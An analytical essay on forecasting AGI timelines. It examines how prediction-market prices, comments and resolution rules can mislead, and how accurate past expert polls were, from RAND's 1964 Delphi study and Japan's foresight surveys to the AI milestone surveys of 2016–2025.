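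A forecaster who sees a price has to work backward to the traders' beliefs. A price of 50 cents on a nine-year contract is consistent with any shared belief from 29% to 71%. Kalshi's 44% for an announcement before 2030, with three years left until the deadline, is consistent with 37% to 49%. If the site pays interest at the market rate on money in open contracts, the range shrinks to a single value, so the site's rules on interest are worth checking first.

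Traders can sell a contract before it resolves. Someone who buys at 50 cents hoping to sell at 60 next month is betting on what other traders will think then, so the price may follow fashions in opinion about AGI.

AGI may also change what a payout is worth. One Manifold commenter argued that betting NO was the only reasonable choice, because people would have no use for winnings if AGI arrived. Another replied that AGI would come and people would be fine for quite some time afterwards. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance but thinks a dollar will be worth only a quarter as much to them if it arrives. A Yes contract bought at 20 cents either gains 80 cents, worth 20 cents to them, or loses 20 cents. Even ignoring interest, that trader won't pay more than 20 cents for a contract on an event they think is 50% likely.

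Metaculus users don't tie up any money, so interest rates can't distort their forecasts. But they earn points for an AGI question only when it resolves, which could take decades. The formal deadline for the question on weakly general AI is 1 January 2200.

### Thin trading, wash trading and manipulation

When a market has few traders, a few trades can move its price a long way. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year an AI will pass a demanding Turing test, has about 1,100 traders. It has shown an expected year of 2036 at one time and 2046 at another, and about 1.1 million mana had been traded in total both times. The ten-year shift therefore took less than 100,000 mana of trading, under a tenth of the total.

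Trading volume is a poor guide to how much opinion is behind a price. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, about 1,000 people traded $358,000 on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025. In one trade, someone sold 1,750 Yes contracts at 0.1 cents each, for $1.75, and someone else sold 1,750 No contracts at 99.9 cents each, for nearly $1,750. Both were cashing out of a question that was all but settled. The trade provided no new information about AGI, but it can add $1,750 to the volume, depending on how a site counts.

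Some traders trade with themselves through two accounts, which is called wash trading. This makes a contract look busy, but the trades don't reflect anyone's opinion about the outcome. Struct lists fees of $0 for the 2025 contract, so a wash trader would have paid almost nothing. The gap between the Yes and No prices is harder to fake, because anyone who offers a false price risks having someone accept it.

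Manipulating a market price costs more than stuffing a straw poll. Suppose AGI by some date is 14% likely and a campaigner wants headlines that say 25%. Buying 100,000 Yes contracts at an average of 20 cents costs $20,000, of which the campaigner should expect to lose $6,000. Other traders can then sell at 25 cents, and each sale pushes the price back toward 14. This protection fails for distant dates, because traders who correct the price must tie up their money for years. If everybody thought a nine-year contract was 10% likely, a campaigner could push the price to 35 cents and no one would earn more by buying No and waiting than by collecting interest elsewhere.

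People with inside knowledge can make a price more accurate. In late 2025, The Information reported that companies were trying to stop employees from using confidential information to bet, and that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only want to know what will happen. That holds for a contract on when a company will release a model. On a contract about whether OpenAI will announce AGI, insiders know about the company's plans, but those plans don't show whether its system is generally intelligent.

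### Who decides whether AGI has arrived?

A contract pays according to its written rules. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that traders constantly exploit rules that don't match the apparent meaning of a question. The rules for AGI contracts often leave a lot open to interpretation.

A Manifold user created *Will we get AGI before 2026?* as part of a long series of markets and later deleted their account, leaving moderators to decide what counted as AGI. One moderator proposed tying the series to the Turing test market. They disclosed a conflict of interest, since they were betting heavily on NO, and said they expected the Turing test to be easier to pass than the main alternative, an AI that can replace a remote worker.

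Several traders objected. One had bet because the market didn't seem to depend on a Turing test. Another pointed out that the description required an AI to learn quickly and from experience, and argued that an AI could replace a remote worker without doing either. A third asked why the criteria needed changing, and the moderator answered that nobody wanted to change them, only to clarify what phrases such as "learns quickly" meant.

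In November 2025, a moderator linked the 2027 market to yet another market, on the year of AGI. If that market resolves NO for 2026 and every earlier year, the 2027 market resolves NO. If it resolves YES for any of those years, the moderators will look at the details. Someone who buys YES in the 2027 market is therefore betting on both AI progress and how strict the moderators will be.

The rules on the real-money sites are narrower. Kalshi takes its answer from OpenAI. The 2025 Polymarket contract relied mainly on official information from the company but also allowed "a consensus of credible reporting". A half-serious remark by an executive, or a claim of AGI "in some sense", could cause a dispute under either rule.

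News reports often leave out the rules. On 10 October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* told investors that the figure was far too high to ignore because traders had real money at risk. It did not say what would count as a pause, such as a halt to all training or a short delay to one model. The site's *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, published the same day, did not define a burst. Without the rules, an investor can't learn much from either number.

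### Reading the comments

The threads under these contracts are most useful for explaining what a price means. On Manifold's 2027 market, somebody asked why the price had fallen in 2025. One trader thought excitement over OpenAI's o3 model had faded, then noticed that the fall had begun before o3 came out. Another replied that people had probably realised the creator was gone and expected moderators to be stricter. If so, the price fell without anyone becoming less optimistic about AI. A forecaster who saw only the graph would probably have read the fall as bad news about AI progress.

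Comments can also bring in facts that a reader can check. One comment linked to a study in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time in a Turing test. That result matters a lot for a market that depends on a Turing test but very little for one that requires quick learning. The number of people who agree with such a comment should not affect how much weight it gets.

Researchers have looked for signs of accuracy in forecasters' written explanations, or rationales. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied predictions on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and in financial analysts' reports. They measured features such as uncertainty, readability and emotion, and showed that a model could predict forecasters' skill from their language alone. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*,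 Karvetski and colleagues (2022) compared rationales from forecasters of very different ability. The best forecasters weighed opposing considerations more and compared the event with similar past cases more often. Training and teamwork made forecasters more accurate and also moved their writing in this direction.

So a comment that starts from how often similar things have happened, then explains why this case might differ, probably comes from a better forecaster than a comment that only predicts the end of the world. Both findings rest on questions that resolved fairly soon, though, and nobody can yet score rationales about AGI the same way. Writing style has also become easier to imitate, since AI systems can write balanced paragraphs with comparison cases on request.

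A rationale can show how independent a forecast is. One superforecaster in the ForecastBench data wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Anyone who treats that forecast and the market price as separate evidence is mostly counting the price twice.

Counting comments is much less useful. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus question on weakly general AI gained 52 comments while the community's forecast date moved later by eight months. By the latest figures, it had gained another 65 comments, while the date had moved earlier by more than nine months. The count rose in both periods, so a forecaster can't use it to tell which way opinion is moving.

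Votes on comments can also favor jokes over serious points. Metaculus lets people vote on "key factors" that might change a forecast date. In October 2025, the factors listed under Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) included an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, apparently a joke about Hitler. It had 22 votes. Export controls on chips and delays in electricity supply, which might slow AI down, had none.

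Comments don't always come from different people, or from people at all. One long post on Manifold's 2027 market came from an account run by three copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. The post disclosed this and argued that AGI by 2027 was unlikely, partly because the copies lose their working memory whenever their context fills up and have to rebuild it from notes. A forecaster can check that claim about memory and use it, but shouldn't count the post as another vote for NO, because the same operator could have run thirty copies as easily as three.

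## How accurate were polls about earlier technologies?

Hardly any forecasts about AGI have resolved yet, so the longest record of expert polls on technology comes from other subjects. Many of these polls used the Delphi method, in which experts fill in a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed it at RAND. Gordon (2016) explains in *The Delphi Method* that RAND's researchers had noticed that the loudest person in a meeting often won the argument, and that people disliked dropping an opinion in front of colleagues. They kept participants anonymous and passed on the reasons for extreme answers, so that a lone dissenter could persuade the others.

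The Delphi method deliberately shows participants each other's views. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes experiments from 1968 in which this feedback made group estimates more accurate. In Japan's national Delphi surveys, the second round usually changes little. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba) found that opinions converged and that about a fifth of the forecast dates shifted later by two or three years.

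### The RAND study of 1964

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) invited about 150 people to forecast up to fifty years ahead, and 82 took part. Just over half were RAND employees or consultants. The others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and population, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

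The panel on scientific breakthroughs listed inventions that the world needed and might have within fifty years. Members then divided their probability for each of 49 items among several periods. For each item, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each member thought the invention 50% likely, then took the median of those years. The Effective Altruism Forum poll used the same two steps.

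A panel's forecast could shift by decades between rounds. The median date for widespread use of personality-control drugs was first 2050, then 2000 and finally 1983. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds, and the panel's membership had changed slightly. They suspected that the clearer wording had helped narrow the range of answers, but they were even less sure why the median had moved.

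| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, simple birth control, such as a pill | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Achieved |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No plant supplies electricity |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |

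Gordon later reviewed the study and listed 13 forecasts as on target, including organ transplants, desalination and automated translation, and five as big misses. Gordon called this review cursory, and considered only whether the predicted developments happened, not when. The panel on automation expected grammatically correct machine translation between 1974 and 1979, roughly forty years too early. The birth control forecast was easy because the pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960.

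Most of the forecasts that missed were also too early. The study's forecast for 1984 included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and its forecast for 2000 included people landing on Mars. The automation panel expected office automation to displace about a quarter of the workforce in the second half of the 1970s.

The population panel erred in the other direction. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. It expected 8 billion in 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020, as Bauman (2020) points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future*. The panel members agreed fairly well on when birth control would be available, and their answers varied most on how widely people would accept it.

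### Japan's national surveys

About every five years since 1971, Japan has asked experts when several hundred specific developments, called topics, will happen within the next thirty years. The twelfth survey ran from 2022 to 2024 (Kurogi, *第12回科学技術予測調査*). Each topic's date is the median of the experts' answers. If the experts were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, roughly half of the topics should have happened by their dates.

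For *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) had expert committees judge which of the 1971 topics had come true by 1996. They rated 151 (26%) as fully realised, 225 (38%) as partially realised and 212 (36%) as unrealised. The committees left out 56 topics with dates after 1996 that had not happened, but kept topics with late dates that had. This seems to favour the forecasts, but it makes almost no difference to the result. Counting only topics that experts expected by 1995 still gives 26% fully realised and 64% at least partially realised.

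A larger problem is that the committees counted a forecast as correct if the event had happened by 1996, even if it happened later than predicted. The breakdown by date shows how much this raised the measured accuracy.

| Date the experts gave in 1971 | Topics | Fully realised by 1996 | At least partially realised by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 29 | 45% | 86% |
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 37% | 76% |
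| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% |
| After 2000 | 37 | 3% | 22% |

Only 37% of the developments forecast for 1981 to 1985 had fully happened more than a decade later. Only 9% of those forecast for 1991 to 1995 had fully happened, though these were checked at most five years after the forecast date. If partial successes are included, the forecasts for earlier dates look fairly accurate, but those for later dates still look too early.

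A more favourable official figure comes from Yokoo (2011), *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions*, which reported that around 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partially, and took this as a sign that the results were fairly reliable. Yokoo did not compare expected with actual years, because it is often hard to say exactly when something became real, so the 70% is weak evidence of how well experts can predict when a technology will arrive. *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), an assessment by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所 of 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys, also put the share at about 70%.

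*科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (未来工学研究所, 2011) found that the share of topics fully realised after about twenty years fell from 28% for the first survey to 21%, 20%, 16% and 10% for the next four. The decline may reflect changes in the topics rather than worse forecasting by the experts. About a quarter of the topics in the first survey had forecast dates in the near future, compared with under 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about widespread use, which depends on society as well as engineering, and judges often marked these as partially realised.

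### Dates that keep moving

Repeated questions make it possible to check forecasts without judging whether they came true. The fifth and sixth surveys, about five years apart, had 382 topics in common. The forecast date moved at least three years later for 342 of them and at least three years earlier for two. For example, the forecast date for being able to predict major earthquakes several days ahead moved from 2010 to 2023, and such prediction is still not possible.

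Some shift toward later dates is expected, because topics that had already come true dropped off the list. But the experts had put most of these developments more than a decade away, so five years without success should have moved their dates only a little. A shift of three years or more on nine in ten topics suggests that the original dates were too optimistic.

Yokoo traced some topics through all five surveys:

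| Survey | Stopping cancer from spreading | Smooth traffic control in big cities |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | | 1983 |
| 1977 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 1997 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 1998 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 2003 |

The cancer topic has two dates in some years because it appeared in two fields. Each time, experts expected success in about 15 to 20 years. In the ninth survey, around 2010, they expected a drug that prevents cancer from spreading to arrive in 2023 and be in general use in 2032.

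### What the experts got wrong

Experts did much better in some fields than others. In the 1971 survey, 34% of the topics on information had fully happened by 1996, but only 13% of those on energy and 10% of those on traffic and transport. Yokoo found that cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space, on top of technical problems. A program can spread quickly once written, but a new kind of power station needs land, money and years of building.

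Experts sometimes expected advances in biology later than they came. Japanese experts answering the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, shortly after the survey. The 1971 survey had come closer, with a date of 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals. Yokoo blamed the use of a median, which can hide the answers of a few well-informed people who see a breakthrough coming. Of 46 life science topics that experts in the fifth survey had expected after 2010, judges rated 29 as at least partially realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early.

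A sceptical minority can also be right. For each of 72 topics in the 1971 survey, at least 30% of respondents said it would never happen. By 1996 only 3% of those topics had fully happened, compared with 26% of all the topics the committees assessed. An organiser who reports only the median date omits this information.

Experts sometimes foresaw what people would do but not the technology they would use. The 1964 panel expected people to print newspapers at home by 2010 at the latest. Japanese experts in 1987 expected electronic newspapers, sent as scrambled broadcasts to subscribers, to be in wide use by 2001. Judges marked the Japanese forecast as unrealised for lack of demand, but by then millions of people were reading newspapers on the web. Both forecasts would have helped someone judge whether printed newspapers were in trouble, but the Japanese one would have misled an investor in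 scrambled broadcasting.

Polls also miss developments that their organisers didn't think to ask about. Gordon and Helmer accepted that their study could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. The Japanese surveys did include many services that people now use online, such as a worldwide system for booking travel and hotels, which experts in 1971 expected by 1980. But a success rate calculated from the surveys' topics doesn't count anything the organisers overlooked, so it leaves out the biggest surprises.

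### Cultured meat and self-driving cars

Predictions about cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells, show that forecasts can be too early when they come mostly from people with something to sell. Over the 2010s, companies, journalists and a few researchers made many public predictions of when it would be on sale, cheap or common. Most of those that had come due by 2021 were too early. A restaurant in Singapore began selling cultured chicken in 2020, but the product was rare and did not compete with ordinary meat on price.

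People collected these predictions afterwards instead of polling a fixed group, so late dates are probably underrepresented, as they are among published predictions about AI. Companies also needed investors, and early dates help attract them. The record shows that forecasters should discount a company's dates for its own product, but it can't show how a survey of independent food scientists would have done.

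The oldest forecast for self-driving cars is again from 1964, when the automation panel's median date for "automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots" was no later than 2010. Cars that could steer themselves on a motorway under a driver's supervision went on general sale in the mid-2010s, and driverless taxis began carrying the public in a few American cities around 2020. Automated highways, in the sense of roads built to guide every car, don't exist. The forecast, made more than forty years ahead, was only a few years off if the autopilot alone counts, but wrong if automated highways were also required.

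### Did long-range forecasters do tolerably or badly?

People who study past technology forecasts disagree about how accurate they were, and much of the argument concerns a list of predictions rather than a poll. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* (2002) describes how a panel of technologists and futurists later graded the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the predictions to be good and timely, with wide differences between fields. A review by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving found Albright's method reasonable.

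The futurist Andy Hines thought the earlier reviewers' grade of about 40% looked low, so he went through the list again. He counted 49% of the items as having clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% as having come close.

Whether a 49% hit rate is good depends on how confident the forecasters were. Suppose "very likely" meant 80%. With 49 successes and 51 failures, the Brier score is 0.49 × 0.04 + 0.51 × 0.64 = 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If the 25 near misses count as successes, the hit rate rises to 74% and the score falls to 0.20, which is better than 0.25. The Japanese experts gave median dates, so they claimed only that about half of their topics would happen by those dates.

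*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped only weakly, and expertise in the specific subject did not help at all, which is a problem for a method that depends on choosing the right experts. People predicted the effects of technologies significantly less well than the technologies themselves, as the 1964 population panel did with birth control.

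Others trust individual writers more than panels. One argument is that official surveys give up accuracy to look respectable. Critics usually reply that novelists such as Asimov and Clarke had a strong incentive to entertain instead. The RAND study can't settle this because it surveyed novelists alongside other panelists and published their answers as medians.

Graders who know what happened can also be unintentionally generous or harsh. In the 2011 figures, 28% of the first Japanese survey's topics were fully realised in 1989, while NISTEP's committees found 26% in 1996. Technologies rarely stop existing, so the drop must come from different judges or a different selection of topics. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey as happening more than five years early, but the judges rated all 13 as only partially realised. One was that human efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat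 budget, and the judges gave it partial credit in 2009, although the planet was warming.

Memorable failures, by contrast, make past forecasts look worse than they were. Bauman lists control over gravity among the 1964 forecasts that were clearly wrong and attributes it to one panellist. But the whole panel estimated when it would happen, and three-quarters answered 2030 or later, or never, so that forecast has not failed yet.

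## How accurate have past polls about AI been?

Experts in Japan's surveys mostly expected technologies to arrive earlier than they did. People who forecast AI made the same mistake for decades, but since about 2022 their biggest errors have been expecting advances too late.

### Dates for human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied many such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), drawing on the MIRI collection discussed earlier. Of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts.

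Writers on AI call this habit Platt's law, after Charles Platt, who observed that people always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that forecasters are comfortable with 30 years because it is soon enough to interest listeners but far enough off that nobody asks which line of research will get there, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

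Later surveys asked experts more systematically, but they defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differently. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), HLMI had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, used a harder definition, under which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The machine learning researchers who answered gave a 50% chance by 2061, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) asked about "every or almost every task" and got a 50% chance by 2060.

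The 2022 ESPAI forecast was 2059 in AI Impacts' first analysis and 2060 in later ones. AI Impacts wrote that the timeline had shortened by eight years since 2016, from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys, and the forecast date had moved only two years earlier. After ChatGPT's release, the 2023 respondents gave 2047.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet because none of the dates has arrived. But researchers from the same field answered the same question about a year apart, and their answers differed by 13 years, so the 2022 group can't have had much idea of what was about to happen.

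### When a median date counts as a miss

A single early or late event is very weak evidence about the accuracy of someone who gave a median date. As with the Japanese surveys, the test is whether about half of many events happen before their median dates.

A poll's measured accuracy depends on when it is scored. Suppose experts give 20 milestones a median date ten years away, and each milestone does have a 50% chance of arriving by then, with the same chance every year until it arrives. After five years, about six of the 20 will have arrived. All six are early, and none of the others can be late yet because no date has passed. A scorer who looked only at those six would conclude that the experts had been far too cautious, even though their medians were correct.

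A scorer can take only the milestones whose 50% years have passed and check whether about half arrived in time. Another option is to use the 10% and 90% years that the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) also collected. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about three of 30 milestones should arrive before their 10% years.

A single new model can also meet five milestones on the day of its release, and a scorer who counts these as five independent results will be too confident about how accurate the poll was.

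### The milestones of 2016 and 2022

In 2016, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 specific milestones. Alexander graded the list in 2023 with the help of judges, using the median year researchers gave for a 50% chance of reaching each milestone. AI Impacts repeated nearly all the questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so the table gives both rounds for some milestones. The outcomes come from Alexander, except the two on mathematics.

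| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | First met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
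| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer well | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Match top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2026 at the latest |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

Alexander concluded that the 2016 experts' predictions were just right overall, with six milestones too early and six too late. Angry Birds was the only milestone still unmet after the year by which the experts had been 90% sure it would be met.

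The balance looks less impressive if we separate the milestones whose predicted dates have passed from the rest. Nine of the 32 milestones had median dates up to the end of 2022. AI met one of them, poker, by its date and three more about a year late or less. The other five, including Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry, were still unmet in 2023. Among the milestones with later dates, AI had already met six at least three years early. So the experts were too optimistic about what they thought was easy and too pessimistic about what they thought was harder, and the two errors cancelled in the total. Most of the milestones they thought were easy were games or physical tasks, while most of the early arrivals involved language or code. It was natural to expect progress to continue in games in 2016, the year an AI first beat a world-class Go champion.

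Some of the grading is disputable. Alexander's table for the 2016 round lists transcribing speech as achieved in 2022 and building a 3D model from a video as achieved in 2021, but the tables for the 2022 round list both as still unmet. Without those two milestones, only four arrived early.

How a survey's answers are combined also affects how accurate it looks. Alexander praised the experts for predicting that AI would be able to write high school essays in 2023, which was exactly right. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the same survey but gave 2026, three years late. Alexander used the median of the researchers' answers, whereas the paper averaged curves fitted to them, as later rounds of the survey did.

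The 2022 round did much worse. By the time Alexander wrote, nine of its milestones had been met, all before their median dates and eight before their 10% years. If the experts had been well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should ever have been met before their 10% years. At least three of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, an AI called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027.

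Alexander wondered whether people had assumed that a survey would not ask about things AI could already do. But ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five of the other milestones, which the median researcher had expected to take four to ten years. The milestones that researchers expected soonest were hardly more likely than the others to have been met, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

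The nine misses are closer to two separate failures than nine. Many researchers did not know what existing systems could do, and hardly any foresaw one particular product.

Alexander's explanation for why the same kind of expert did reasonably well in 2016 and badly in 2022 is that people choose a wait that fits how hard the task sounds. If "hard but not impossible" sounds like six years, researchers in 2016 will say 2022 and researchers in 2022 will say 2028. If the event then happens in 2023, the first group will look more accurate. To test this, Alexander measured how far each date had moved between the rounds. The median shift was three years, halfway between the zero expected if people stuck to their dates and the six expected if they always named the same wait.

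A median forecast can reasonably move later while a milestone remains unmet, as with Metaculus's dates for weakly general AI. That justifies the later date for Angry Birds but not for poker, whose date moved from 2019 to 2027 although AI had won in 2019.

### Mathematics arrived decades early

Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 2066, the latest date they gave for any milestone. The 2023 ESPAI repeated the question and added a harder one, about solving long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the researchers expected journal-quality theorems in 22 years and a Millennium-type problem in 27, or about 2045 and 2050.

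Both had happened by the end of 2026. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI, October 2026). The company also released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Five outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a full Millennium Prize problem, was found with AI and appeared the same month. The researchers' median was therefore about 24 years too late.

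If the chance of success is the same every year, a median 27 years away implies a 7% chance of success within the first three years. One early success would be surprising, but it would not discredit the panel. Here, however, the errors on the Putnam contest, journal theorems and Millennium-type problems are all in the same direction. They shouldn't count as three independent failures, because they partly reflect one cause, since the same models improved at all three.

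Other groups had similar difficulty much closer to the event. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published in November 2025, reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Scored only on that deadline, the forecast does well, with a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. But if the chance was the same each year, 60% over 15 years means only about 6% in the first year, which is when it happened. A forecast can therefore score well on a single distant deadline even if it was badly wrong about timing.

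Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) sets a stricter test, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, five months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the median forecast was December 2035. Only 17 people had made forecasts, and some may not have updated theirs since 2024. Together they still gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030, so a qualifying proof published by then would fall well within the range they thought possible.

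AI progress in mathematics may have been unusually hard for machine learning researchers to foresee. Few of them do research in mathematics, and computers can check many mathematical answers, which gives AI systems a clear signal to learn from. The 2023 panel did better on nearer-term tasks in its own field. Grace and colleagues reported at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download a large language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) on its own. By the end of 2025, AI systems were scoring above a human baseline on a set of research tasks that includes fine-tuning a language model.

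### The AI Digest survey for 2025

ESPAI's respondents were invited by name. The best test of a self-selected online sample comes from the AI Digest, a site about AI progress, which asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The organisers recruited mainly through X and a monthly newsletter, and 421 people took part. Of these, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The survey used the same strict definition of HLMI as ESPAI, whose respondents gave 2047. Three-quarters of the 421 participants saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Some participants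 were strong forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came fourteenth.

The sample leaned heavily toward people who expect AI to change the world soon. For each numerical answer, participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Question | Level when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
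|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software issues | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
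| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Where the table gives two starting levels, OpenAI's o3 model raised the score while the survey was open.

The median benchmark forecast was very close for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low for Cybench. For OSWorld, it was almost 13 points too low against the corrected result, though Epoch AI had called it fairly close when comparing it with an earlier figure of 66.3%. Even these optimists therefore clearly underestimated the results on two of the five benchmarks.

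The written explanations show what went wrong on Cybench. Some people said only that the benchmark looked hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking tasks because such scores would attract scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, people reasoned that companies would train specifically for a benchmark they liked to advertise, and that scores usually rise quickly to about 90% once they start climbing. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound, and it could not fully explain why the score stopped at 81%.

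An accurate median can hide bad forecasts. The combined forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 came within a point of the actual score, partly because two groups of respondents missed in opposite directions. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, people who answered before o3 gave a median that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024. People who answered afterwards had seen the score jump from 2% to 24% within weeks, and their median was somewhat too high. Luck in the measurement also helped, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI, which supplied the final score, never got more than about 19% from o3.

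A few answers were careless. The theoretical maximum scores on the seven RE-Bench tasks average about 1.82, yet some people forecast more than that. Such answers hardly affect the median.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same people were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They expected combined revenue at three AI companies to reach $16 billion, and it reached almost twice that. Misreading the question is unlikely to be the main cause. Nine of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to annualised revenue, as the question did, and only two referred to total revenue for the year.

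Part of the error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure. Its total of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. If people had applied the same multiple to the correct figure, they would have forecast about $21.8 billion. On that assumption, the out-of-date figure explains about 40% of the shortfall, and faster growth than they expected explains the rest. Many participants had written that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8.

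By contrast, forecasters overestimated how much public concern would grow. The share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem rose by about half, while the median forecast was for it to rise about fivefold. Some forecasters expected job losses and safety fears to push the share above 5%. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%, as people asked about rare events often do.

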